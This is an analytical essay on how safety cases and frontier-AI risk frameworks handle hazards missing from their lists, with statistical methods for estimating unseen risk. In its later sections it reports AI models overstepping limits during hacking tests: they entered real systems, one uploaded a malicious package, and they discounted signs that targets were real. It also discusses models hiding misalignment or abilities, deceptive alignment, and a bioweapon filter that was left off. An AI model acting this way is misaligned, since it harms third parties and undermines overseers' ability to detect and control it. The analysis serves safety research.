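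Requiring people to write defeaters is a good reply to Leveson, because it gives somebody the job of finding faults. A reviewer who asked to see the Nimrod's fire-suppression equipment would have helped. But this requirement can become paperwork too. The Nimrod project already had an independent adviser, who had not read the reports.

Defeaters also work much better against specific doubts than against the general doubt that something is missing. A reviewer can always write "there is a serious hazard that nobody has thought of", and the owner can never fully refute it. Bloomfield and Rushby want every argument to be "indefeasible", meaning that the people making it cannot conceive of any new information that would change their minds. This standard is demanding for most claims, but less so for completeness, because people who can't imagine further hazards will meet it easily. It is more honest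 to accept the general doubt as a remaining risk and estimate how large it is.

### Allowing for an unsound argument

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two judgements that a safety case should include: how safe the system is, and how confident its authors can be in that assessment. Someone who is 95% confident should expect to be wrong one time in twenty. Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments, described earlier, combines the two into a single probability.

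Suppose a safety case puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a million. The argument has a 1% chance of being unsound, perhaps because the hazard log is incomplete, and if it is unsound the risk is one in a thousand. Then

total risk = 0.99 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 ≈ 11/1,000,000

The table shows how the total changes with the chance that the argument is unsound.

| Chance that the argument is unsound | Total risk, per million |
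|---|---|
| 10% | 101 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 0.1% | 2 |
| 0.01% | 1.1 |

If the argument has a 1% chance of being unsound, better controls on the listed hazards do little to reduce the total risk. Cutting the risk in the safety case from one in a million to one in a billion only lowers the total from about 11 in a million to 10. Checking the argument more thoroughly would help far more, as would adding a safeguard that still works if the argument is wrong. A safeguard that cut the risk under an unsound argument from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand would lower the total from about 11 in a million to about 2.

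The 1% and the one in a thousand are guesses, and different guesses would give a different answer. An unsound argument also doesn't imply a dangerous system, since a bad proof can have a true conclusion. But leaving out the second term amounts to guessing that it is zero, which is the least plausible guess. The formula is most useful for working backwards from a target risk to the confidence it requires. To keep the total risk to two in a million when the risk under an unsound argument is one in a thousand, the safety case's writers need to be about 99.9% sure of their argument. They can then check whether anyone that sure of a hazard log has ever been right.

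### Safety cases for frontier AI

Researchers began adapting safety cases to the most capable AI systems in 2024, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them part of its research programme that year. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks. Buhl and colleagues expected developers to start with inability arguments, which aim to show that a system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. An inability argument has several steps:

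1. The developer identifies the ways in which an AI system could cause a catastrophe, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon.
2. Experts decide which capabilities a system would need for each, and set a limit, or red line, for each capability.
3. The developer tests the system and shows that it falls short of every red line.
4. The developer allows a margin for improvements after release. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the margin covers a year of better prompting and supporting software, along with further training. If the system improves beyond this margin, the developer must write a new safety case.

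The argument needs a complete list of the routes to catastrophe and a complete list of the capabilities that each route requires. Even if a route is listed, the capabilities listed for it may be wrong. Suppose experts think that an attacker needs a model that can plan a whole biological attack, and they set the red line there. A model that can only solve the one laboratory problem that is stopping a skilled attacker would stay below the red line but could still make the attack possible.

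An inability argument also stops working when the system becomes capable enough. For such systems, Buhl and colleagues suggest arguing that safeguards prevent the harm, or that the system would not use its capabilities to cause it. Both arguments depend more heavily on completeness. A developer who relies on safeguards has to consider every way around them, and can no longer say that the system is too weak to cause harm however people use it.

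Hazards also depend on where a system is used. The lift's owner knows which building the lift is in, but the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know what its customers will build with it. US aviation regulators therefore certify software only as part of a particular aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that AI developers analyse some representative uses in detail. That would give developers a context to work with, but they would have to list the uses, and this list could also be incomplete. Bloomfield and Rushby also think that developers concentrate too narrowly on malicious users and extreme disasters, and neglect small harms that become serious when a system repeats them on a vast scale.

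### Criticism from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the engineering behind it. Their main complaint is that most AI proposals concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. In established industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aircraft. Manufacturers test the engines against bird strikes, but an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development. For an AI model, the equivalent decisions include which data to leave out of training and whether to adopt a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

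Feakins and colleagues also give examples of misunderstandings. In one proposed template, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no argument explaining why those results are enough. An influential early paper recommends that reviewers write a risk case alongside the developer's safety case. But Haddon-Cave had meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and, according to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence had since reviewed and rejected the idea.

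AI researchers justify safety cases partly by their long use in dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues reply that this justification fails if the researchers do not adopt the techniques those industries use. They are right that using the name "safety case" proves nothing by itself, but their argument holds only to the extent that the techniques work. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases make anything safer, though most practitioners think they do. AI researchers do discuss some of the techniques. For example, Buhl and colleagues mention updating a case throughout a system's life. Feakins and colleagues accept this but object that such passages are brief.

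Starting earlier would help with completeness in some ways. Engineers who look for hazards during design can still remove them cheaply, and a log that stays open after release can include new hazards as people report them. The Nimrod's fuel leaks were an early warning of the kind that people could report. But if no smaller failures come before a catastrophe, the log's keepers will have nothing to add until it is too late.

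Feakins and colleagues sketch an example safety case with the top claim that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It covers two hazardous events: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing different ones. For each event, the sketch includes controls during development, at release and afterwards, which improves on a single round of tests. But they describe these as only two of many possible events, so a developer who used the sketch would have to add the others and then argue that none was missing.

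Feakins and colleagues also ask who should decide which hazards belong in the case. Under one early AI proposal, only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths count. They ask how to apply such a threshold to a model that has learned the wrong goal, since the same fault could cause a trivial error in one setting and a disaster in another. If the developer logs the fault only once it looks catastrophic, the log will omit the early, harmless examples. Regulations and published standards settle much of this question in other industries, but Feakins and colleagues found no equivalent for frontier AI.

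## How AI developers treat catastrophes that are not on their lists

An AI developer writing a safety framework has to choose which catastrophes it covers. Until 2025 developers could choose almost freely, but two sets of rules now limit the choice. The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and these companies can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework.

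### The lists in use

The table lists the catastrophes named in those rules and in three developers' frameworks, with each document's date. Misaligned AI acts on aims its developers did not intend. Automated research is on some lists because AI that does the work of whole research teams could make progress too fast for safeguards to keep up.

| Document | Catastrophes it names |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons; new kinds; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
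| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misaligned AI |
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control over AI |
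| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | Help with the same four kinds of weapon; cyberattacks and serious crimes by unsupervised AI; AI that evades its developer's or user's control |

All five lists include biological weapons, but this agreement is only weak evidence that the lists are complete, because the people who wrote them read the same research and one another's documents. The differences between the lists are more informative. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, and five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own. Every list except Anthropic's includes cyberattacks.

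OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the company can measure it. This requirement is practical because the framework compares measurements with thresholds, but it excludes any danger that nobody can measure yet, however serious. OpenAI keeps a second list of research categories for some of these dangers, including nuclear and radiological weapons and models that hide their abilities.

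SB 53 leaves the least room for catastrophes that are not on its list. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a model could contribute, in one of the ways in the table, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. If a model accidentally wrecked a power grid while working under close human supervision, the incident would probably fall outside the definition.

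The EU Code comes closest to having a category for scenarios that are not on its list. Developers who sign it must assess the four named risks and also run a structured search for others, considering threats to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A record of that search cannot show that the developer found every risk.

### SaferAI's scores

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines how far developers have promised to look beyond their lists. The study, done for the French non-profit SaferAI, scores the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is in charge. For each company and criterion, the study gives a score, the passages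 behind it and a suggested improvement.

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median | Best practice from every company combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
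| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The researchers looked for open-ended red teaming, in which people probe a model without choosing a specific harm to test for beforehand. The frameworks tended to start from fixed categories such as weapons and cyberattacks, and did not set out a way to detect new threats. Companies could greatly improve their governance by copying each other, but even a framework that combined theirs would score less than half the maximum for identifying risks.

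The scores are based on what companies have written. A company may do a lot of open-ended red teaming without promising any, and Stelling and colleagues warn that written commitments may not match practice. They scored whether a commitment was present, not whether it was good, so a company could gain marks by promising an ineffective search. The scoring involves judgement, and one of the researchers, Siméon Campos, also helped write the benchmark from which the criteria come. A score of 34% doesn't mean a company is twice as safe as one that scores 17%, because the percentages don't measure danger.

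The results are also out of date for Anthropic, which rewrote its policy in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current in December.

The near-zero scores are still informative because developers' promises matter more than they used to. As Stelling and colleagues explain, California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, although nobody knows yet what a court would count as a violation. A developer can therefore be fined for skipping an open-ended search only if it promised one. The law may make developers more reliable about the threats on their lists but more reluctant to promise to look for others.

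### What Anthropic's policy used to require

Anthropic publishes more about its choice of threats than most developers do. The second version of its policy, from October 2024, required the company to make a compelling case, for each dangerous capability it tracked, that it was not leaving out any threat model with substantial risk. In many safety cases, this claim of completeness is left unstated.

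Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has no such rule. The company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must state the criteria Anthropic used to choose its threat models, cover at least the four in the table, assess the overall level of risk, and explain why the benefits justify that risk.

Anthropic requires outside review only in some cases, for example when a report covers AI that can automate research and the company has removed important information from the public version. The reviewers judge whether the report contains enough information to assess "the identified risks". Kelly warned about the word "identified" in safety cases. The reviewers must also report any disagreement with the main claims, so they can object that a threat is missing, but looking for missing threats is not part of their task under the policy.

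Anthropic's old rule was probably too strong for anyone to satisfy honestly, and a company that must make a compelling case before every release may end up repeating the same paragraph. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite welcomed the end of some older requirements that had been "distorting our safety efforts", but did not single out this one. Still, the old rule made someone write down why the list was long enough. Anthropic could have kept that written reasoning by asking for an estimate of the risk left out instead of a case that it was small.

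### How Anthropic chose four threats

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February was the first under the new policy, and its appendix gives the criteria for putting a threat on the list:

- the threat combines high potential damage with high likelihood, which Anthropic sometimes estimates roughly by multiplying the two;
- AI clearly adds to the risk from other technologies and existing conditions;
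- the scenario survives a comparison with history, so kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging get lower priority unless there is a specific reason to think AI will change that;
- some other factors favour it, such as whether work on this threat would help with others, and whether the threat would give little warning.

Anthropic argues that it can build stronger safeguards by concentrating on a few risks than by "spreading ourselves thin" over many, and that safeguards against one threat often partly protect against others. Bank capital is similarly useful against losses that nobody listed in advance. Some AI safeguards carry over more than others. Better protection against theft of a model would help against almost any thief, whatever the motive, but a filter that blocks questions about viruses would not help against a cyberattack.

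The warning criterion suits catastrophes. A developer can respond to a harm that builds up slowly even if it was not on the list, so it makes sense to reserve the list's limited places for harms that arrive suddenly.

The comparison with history is more doubtful, because it would have counted against the scenario of a 15.7-metre wave at Fukushima, where no such tsunami was on record. Anthropic's exception for specific reasons would have allowed that scenario, since TEPCO had a warning from a government body, but people can give specific reasons to consider a threat only once they understand it fairly well.

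The criteria only rank threats that somebody has already proposed. Anthropic has teams that study a much wider range of harms, including political bias, effects on jobs and the use of its models in cyberattacks, and they might well identify a new catastrophic threat. But the report doesn't describe a procedure for adding it to the list.

### A term for what is missing

The August report did something unusual for the threat from misalignment. It gave the part of the risk outside its own list a separate place in the calculation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for that month devotes a numbered claim to it, "Threat modeling is sufficient". According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, the report divides the expected catastrophic harm into three parts:

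total harm = covered + uncovered + engineered

The covered part is harm from misalignment that arises by itself in training and acts through one of eight pathways that Anthropic describes. The uncovered part is harm from misalignment that arises the same way but acts through some other pathway. It is the row for "other", or u × m, in Kaplan and Garrick's table. Engineered harm comes from misalignment that a person or an AI system deliberately introduced.

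Anthropic then breaks the covered part down further. It separates misalignment that the company already has reason to believe exists from two unknown kinds, one that would affect a model's behaviour widely and one that would appear only in particular circumstances. For each of the three,

harm = probability that it occurs × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one kind of misalignment has a 1% probability and would cause 1,000 units of harm, and that safeguards would prevent 90% of it. It contributes 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 1 unit of expected harm. Anthropic uses words such as "low" and "very low" instead of numbers, but a critic can still say which factor looks wrong. A very small product also becomes large only if more than one factor is wrong by a lot.

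The part of the risk outside the list has no such factors. According to the LessWrong analysis, Anthropic argues that it thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, identified the eight pathways, and has a strong case that each is either unlikely or stoppable. The analysis describes this argument as unsatisfying. For engineered harm, Anthropic argues that planting misalignment undetected would be difficult and that few people would have a motive to cause a catastrophe this way.

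The last step in the argument about uncovered pathways addresses the covered ones instead. A strong case for each of the eight pathways shows that the risk from those eight is small, and Anthropic has already accounted for that. It is evidence about a ninth pathway only if the ninth would face the same obstacles.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a company's success in dealing with eight listed dangers is evidence about other dangers only if it built its safeguards without those eight in mind. For the same reason, researchers test a model on examples they kept out of its training. A company could test its safeguards this way by asking outsiders to invent threats that its safety team had not seen and checking whether the existing safeguards would stop them.

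Anthropic could make a better argument than the one about careful thought. Most ways for a model to cause a catastrophe on its own seem to require it to act against its developer for some time without anyone noticing. The first claim in the August report is that the models are unlikely to be able to do this. If that is right, it is a reason to expect less risk from unlisted pathways as well as listed ones.

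However, much of the rest of the argument depends on the same claim. Anthropic treats the lack of evidence for serious misalignment as a sign that there is none, which is reasonable only if its models can't hide such evidence. According to Mowshowitz, the report concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. A single mistake could therefore lead Anthropic to underestimate the risk both from the pathways on its list and from those missing from it. The report's limitations section has four headings, which include the possibility that models are better at hiding things than Anthropic believes, but not the possibility that the list is missing a pathway.

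The three-part sum also shows that a small covered part doesn't make the total small. Harm can't be negative, so the total is at least as large as its largest part. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment as low, so the overall risk could not have been "very low", no matter how good the case about the eight pathways was.

The August report is still better than the usual practice of not mentioning the risk outside the list, which in effect counts that risk as zero. Anthropic's own calculation needed an argument that its list was long enough, although its policy no longer required one.

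### Eleven months without a filter

In 2026, outsiders had a rare chance to compare the lists with what went wrong in two sets of events. Neither was a catastrophe, so they are better evidence of how gaps in the lists arise than of how likely a catastrophe is.

Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that screen exchanges with its models and block those that could help somebody build a biological weapon. It first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on 133 million exchanges between its models and about 50,000 outside contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz explains that the contractors were giving feedback on the models' answers, and that the exchanges were exempt because they were labeled for internal use.

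Biological weapons and the classifier were both on the list throughout. When the February report came out, the gap had been open for about nine months. The report rated the risk from known kinds of weapon as "very low but not negligible", and its summary listed the classifiers among the safeguards, along with manual vetting of users who had exemptions. The hazard was therefore listed but misdescribed. An engineer reading the entry would have seen a serious danger with a strong control, as with the fire equipment in the Nimrod's safety case.

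The direct danger was probably small. If one person in a million would seriously try to build such a weapon, a group of 50,000 has about a 5% chance of including at least one. That person would also have had to discover that the filter was off and then succeed in building the weapon. The one-in-a-million figure is a guess, but there is no obvious reason to expect terrorists to be more common among contractors who rate chatbot answers for money.

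According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic was most worried that if a mistake of this size could last for almost a year, there may be others like it. That is the right lesson, because the gap is little evidence of whether contractors are dangerous but considerable evidence of how reliable a risk report's claim that a safeguard is in place is. The August report retroactively changed the February rating from "very low" to "low".

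To find this gap, somebody had to check whether the classifier was running on every kind of traffic, including traffic that the system labeled as exempt. Brainstorming about new threats would not have revealed it.

### Tests that reached real systems

The other events happened during safety tests. To measure how good a model is at hacking, developers switch off its usual safeguards and ask it to break into practice systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that on 30 July the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had got into real computer systems. The models had internet access because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own tests, in which the testers had deliberately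 given it internet access.

Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident of its own by 9 September, when it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The models in these four cases had been told they were in a simulation, but Anthropic still judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. In one case Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

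Anthropic's policy has no row for cyberattacks, so in one sense the company had ruled them out. But earlier versions of the policy named cyber operations as a capability to investigate, and Anthropic publishes the results of its hacking tests whenever it releases a major model.

The list includes misaligned AI, but in the February report this entry was about a model that uses its position inside an organisation to tamper with the organisation's work in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. A model that breaks into a stranger's server because it thinks the server is part of an exercise does not fit this description well. The February description did allow for "innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations. According to Mowshowitz, the August version excludes honest mistakes and careless code, so the entry became narrower on this point at a time when events gave some reason to widen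 it.

In the three July incidents, the testers also relied on a safeguard that wasn't in place, because they wrongly believed that the environment was sealed. Testers who switch off a model's safeguards rely entirely on the environment to contain it. Either fault alone would have mattered much less, because a model is less likely to attack anything with its safeguards on and can't reach anyone from inside a sealed system. In the British test, by contrast, the testers knew that the model had internet access but misjudged what it would do with it.

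The incidents also show that a model can go unnoticed without hiding what it is doing, if nobody is looking. This weakens the best argument for ignoring unlisted pathways, which depends on a dangerous model having to hide its actions. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, yet Mowshowitz writes that the company did not notice the first three until a large review of old tests, which it began after OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

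Mowshowitz counts 141,006 test runs in which models had unintended internet access. Three intrusions occurred in those runs, or about one in 47,000. Someone who closely watched 1,000 of the runs, chosen at random, would have had only about a 2% chance of seeing an intrusion.

An internal team at OpenAI noticed unauthorised communication by the models in late May, according to an OpenAI report cited in a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman. Nobody explained the significance of this warning to people who could have acted. Some people also knew about TEPCO's wave and the Nimrod's leaking couplings, but their knowledge did not change the official assessment.

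These events were all fairly easy to foresee. People have worried for decades about an AI system escaping from its test environment, and engineers know that filters sometimes fail to run. Developers left these events out because of decisions about scope and because they trusted safeguards that nobody had checked. This does not show that unimagined catastrophes are rare, since developers have had only a few years to encounter one.

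### How the ratings changed

The next table gives Anthropic's ratings in its two reports. The August column relies partly on Mowshowitz's account.

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low |
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible (later revised to low) | Low but not negligible |
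| New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment because of the cybersecurity incidents. In the system card for its next models, Anthropic said the rating reflected its increased uncertainty after those incidents.

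According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought its arguments about misalignment probably still supported "very low", but it chose the higher rating because recent events had made it less sure of those arguments. This kind of correction follows from Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments.

But words are a poor way to record it. Anthropic does not strictly define the difference between "very low" and "low", so outsiders can't tell whether the estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold. Four low risks also add up to more than any one of them, but verbal ratings can't be added.

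### The objection about cyberattacks

Mowshowitz finds it odd that Anthropic leaves cyberattacks off its core list. He understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough by themselves, but he thinks the company has to deal with them in practice.

Anthropic's policy reserves the word "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and a break-in at a few companies is far less severe. The policy is also only one part of Anthropic's safety work. The company treats the narrower definitions in laws such as SB 53 in separate documents, and Anthropic (2026) describes a Frontier Compliance Framework that the company keeps alongside the policy. Anthropic can therefore address a cyber threat elsewhere even if the Risk Report omits it.

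This is a fair defence of the policy's scope but a weaker defence of the risk rating. The summer's incidents were cyberattacks, which the policy excludes, but they changed the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment, which it includes. A model that ignores signs that the system it is hacking is real might ignore similar signs while doing research inside Anthropic. The company made this connection itself when it raised the rating, but only after the incidents.

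OpenAI and Google DeepMind list cyberattacks in their frameworks, but their models still entered real systems. The entries mostly concern people who use a model to attack others. Adding cyberattacks to Anthropic's list would not have been enough unless the list also covered attacks that come from a test.

### Threats that nobody understands yet

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, make a more basic criticism. They think that developers cannot at present justify well many of the assumptions they need to conclude from tests that a model is safe. *Declare and Justify* (2024) sets out these assumptions, which include that the developer's threat modelling is comprehensive, that the test tasks are good substitutes for the real danger, and that the testers have brought out everything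 the model can do.

Dangers are hardest to list when an AI is more capable than the people assessing it. A biologist can list most of the steps in making a known weapon, because people have made such weapons before. Nobody has a comparable list for a system that is much better than any human at science and planning, and nobody can write a test for a method that no one has thought of. On this view, passing every test on the list may become weaker evidence of safety as models improve.

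The MIRI researchers want developers to state these assumptions and regulators to check them. They argue that a developer who can't justify them well enough should have to halt development, just as if the tests had found unacceptable danger. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as safety cases do.

However, if the rule strictly required developers to show that their list of catastrophes is complete, it might never allow anyone to proceed. MIRI might accept that result, since it has argued for stopping the development of much more powerful AI, but a regulator who wants a usable standard would have to decide how much justification is enough. The same rule would have prevented the first nuclear reactors and perhaps the first aircraft. Kaplan and Garrick reply that every alternative also has an incomplete risk analysis, but their reply is weaker here because one alternative is to keep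 using existing models.

Anthropic gives a different reason for not stopping. It argues in its policy that if it paused while less careful companies went on, those companies would set the pace and the world might become less safe. This could be right, and Anthropic promises to delay in some circumstances, for instance if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But the argument is about who should take the risk. It would hold equally well if the risk from unlisted catastrophes were large, so it gives no reason to think that risk is small.

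### Outside reviewers and auditors

METR, an outside non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has already found problems with how Anthropic describes a threat that is on its list. It reviewed the February report's section on automated research, which concentrated on whether a model could do all of a researcher's work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* raised the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could fully automate it, and that this speed-up might also lead to the dangers Anthropic had in mind.

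Anthropic's policy does count a dramatic acceleration, but the term has been hard to define. The threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly results from automation. On 8 July 2026 the company clarified that AI can double the speed of research without crossing this threshold. This happens if progress would have slowed to half its former pace without AI's help and AI has only made up the difference, so that progress is no faster than before. Anthropic argues that a steady pace gives little reason to expect a runaway acceleration.

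The August report applied this definition to the models Anthropic had a week later, on 15 July. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from those models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and much unpublished data. An outsider who had seen only the public version would have found it much harder to disagree about the threshold.

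Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

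Those standards will largely determine whether the auditors help with catastrophes missing from the lists. An auditor who tested whether each safeguard works on every kind of traffic could have found the gap in Anthropic's classifiers, and one who tried to reach the internet from inside a test environment could have found the fault behind the July incidents. A competent auditor could make both checks without any theory of advanced AI. But auditors commonly compare a company's conduct with its own written policy. Anthropic's policy already provides for a review of that kind about once a year, covering procedures and not substantive outcomes. A company that followed every rule for the four threats on its list would pass such a review even if it had never looked for other threats.

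## Estimating how much probability a list leaves out

Anthropic's August report includes a separate term for harm from unlisted pathways in its calculation but doesn't assign it a number. Statisticians can estimate the probability that a list leaves out when the list is a random sample, meaning that its scenarios are independent draws from the same process that will produce future events. Records of market days or test results sometimes come close to being random samples.

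### What a clean record proves

If an event has probability p in each trial, the chance that N independent trials all miss it is

(1 − p)^N

If a simulator produces a disaster with probability p = 0.001 on each draw, a bank that draws N = 1,000 outcomes has about a 37% chance of never seeing it. With 5,000 draws, the chance falls to 0.7%.

The same formula also works in reverse. Suppose a system has passed n trials without a failure. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

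95% upper bound on p = 3/n

After 1,000 failure-free trials the bound is 0.3%, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million failure-free trials. One failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n. The 95% means that if the true probability were above the bound, a record with this few failures would occur less than 5% of the time, not that the system has a 95% chance of being this safe.

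American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show at this level of confidence that it is no worse. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) lists "extensive mileage requirements" as the main lesson of such estimates. After a major software update, the earlier miles may no longer count.

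For a rare catastrophe, the bound is usually too loose to help. In the first section's warehouse example, the probability of an unlisted event was 0.1% a year. If the owner has kept records for fifty years and never seen an unlisted event, the bound is 6% a year, which is 60 times the true probability. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would require 3,000 years of records with no unlisted event, or one such year from each of 3,000 similar warehouses, provided that they share the same risks and do not fail together.

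### The Good–Turing estimate

An assessor who has already seen several types of failure may want to know how likely the next test is to reveal a new type. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked out an answer while trying to break the German Enigma cipher, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). If f₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once in n tests, then

estimated probability of a new type = f₁/n

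If 12 types of failure have each appeared once in 1,000 tests, the next test has about a 1.2% chance of showing a type nobody has seen.

The formula works because any of the 1,000 tests could equally well have come last. A test in that position would have shown something new only if its type appears nowhere else in the sample, which is true of 12 tests. This argument estimates the probability missed by 999 tests rather than 1,000, so the formula is very slightly too high on average.

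If five other types appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation puts the estimate's standard error at √(12 + 2 × 5)/1,000, or about half a percentage point. The formula also gives zero whenever every observed type has appeared at least twice, even though some types may still be missing from the list.

The 1.2% is a total. It could belong to one unseen type of failure or be spread over a thousand, and the formula doesn't show which.

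### Software testing

A fuzzer is a program that tries to crash another program by feeding it huge numbers of partly random inputs. If it runs for a day without causing a crash, its operator needs a way to judge what it may have missed. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed a method from ecologists, who use the Good–Turing formula to estimate what share of the animals in a forest belong to species they have not yet caught. Each path through the code counts as a species.

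Böhme ran a popular fuzzer on a widely used image library and estimated the share of paths it had found. The last row of the table follows from those estimates.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated total number of paths | about 6,400 | about 5,200 |

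After a week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and no crashes, and the estimated total was 5,408 paths. Compared with that total, the first estimate was too high and the second too low. The number of missing types is harder to estimate than their combined probability, because very rare types can add a lot to the number while adding almost nothing to the probability.

Böhme notes that these guarantees cover only inputs the fuzzer can generate. Many fuzzers also violate the assumption of independent draws, because they build new inputs from earlier ones that triggered new behavior. The estimates were still fairly accurate in Böhme's experiments, with some exceptions. In one run, he predicted from the first ten minutes that the fuzzer would reach 71.7% of the program's statements by minute fifteen, but it reached 83.3%. According to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025),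 later work by Böhme and colleagues showed that existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk when fuzzers build on earlier inputs.

### Driving scenarios

The safety standard for automated driving, ISO 21448, requires developers to use statistical testing to show that the risk from scenarios nobody has identified is low enough, as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts Good–Turing to machine-learning systems in general. It extends the estimate beyond situations a system has never encountered to include those it has encountered too rarely to handle reliably.

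In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to sort recorded motorway traffic into categories, then added an imaginary category with an assumed probability. They calculated how many recordings a developer would need to be confident of having seen every category, including the imaginary one.

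For the imaginary category alone, this is the same formula as the one for missed events. If the developer assumes the category has a probability of 0.1%, they need about 3,000 recordings to be 95% sure of seeing it, or about 30,000 if they assume 0.01%. The method is useful for planning how much data to collect, but it does not estimate what is missing, because the developer chooses the probability.

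Collecting enough data may also be too expensive. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns of this when much of the danger comes from a great many events that are each very rare. Suppose one undiscovered hazard affects 1% of trips. A fleet will almost certainly meet it within 10,000 trips. If the same 1% is spread over 1,000 hazards that each affect one trip in 100,000, the fleet will still have missed about 905 of them after 10,000 trips, and the unlisted probability will have fallen only to about 0.9%. The Good–Turing estimate would reflect this, since about 90 hazards would have appeared exactly once, but knowing the size of the gap would not reduce the number of trips needed to close it.

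The result also depends on how finely the developer divides traffic into categories. With a single category called "pedestrian crosses the road", the list looks complete after the first pedestrian, although a child running out from behind a bus needs a different response. Finer categories describe traffic better but take more data to fill, as Roßberg and colleagues discuss. Developers have no agreed standard for when a list is complete. One proposed definition requires that they have "adequately captured" all relevant situations, but de Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* that this definition does not explain what "adequately" means.

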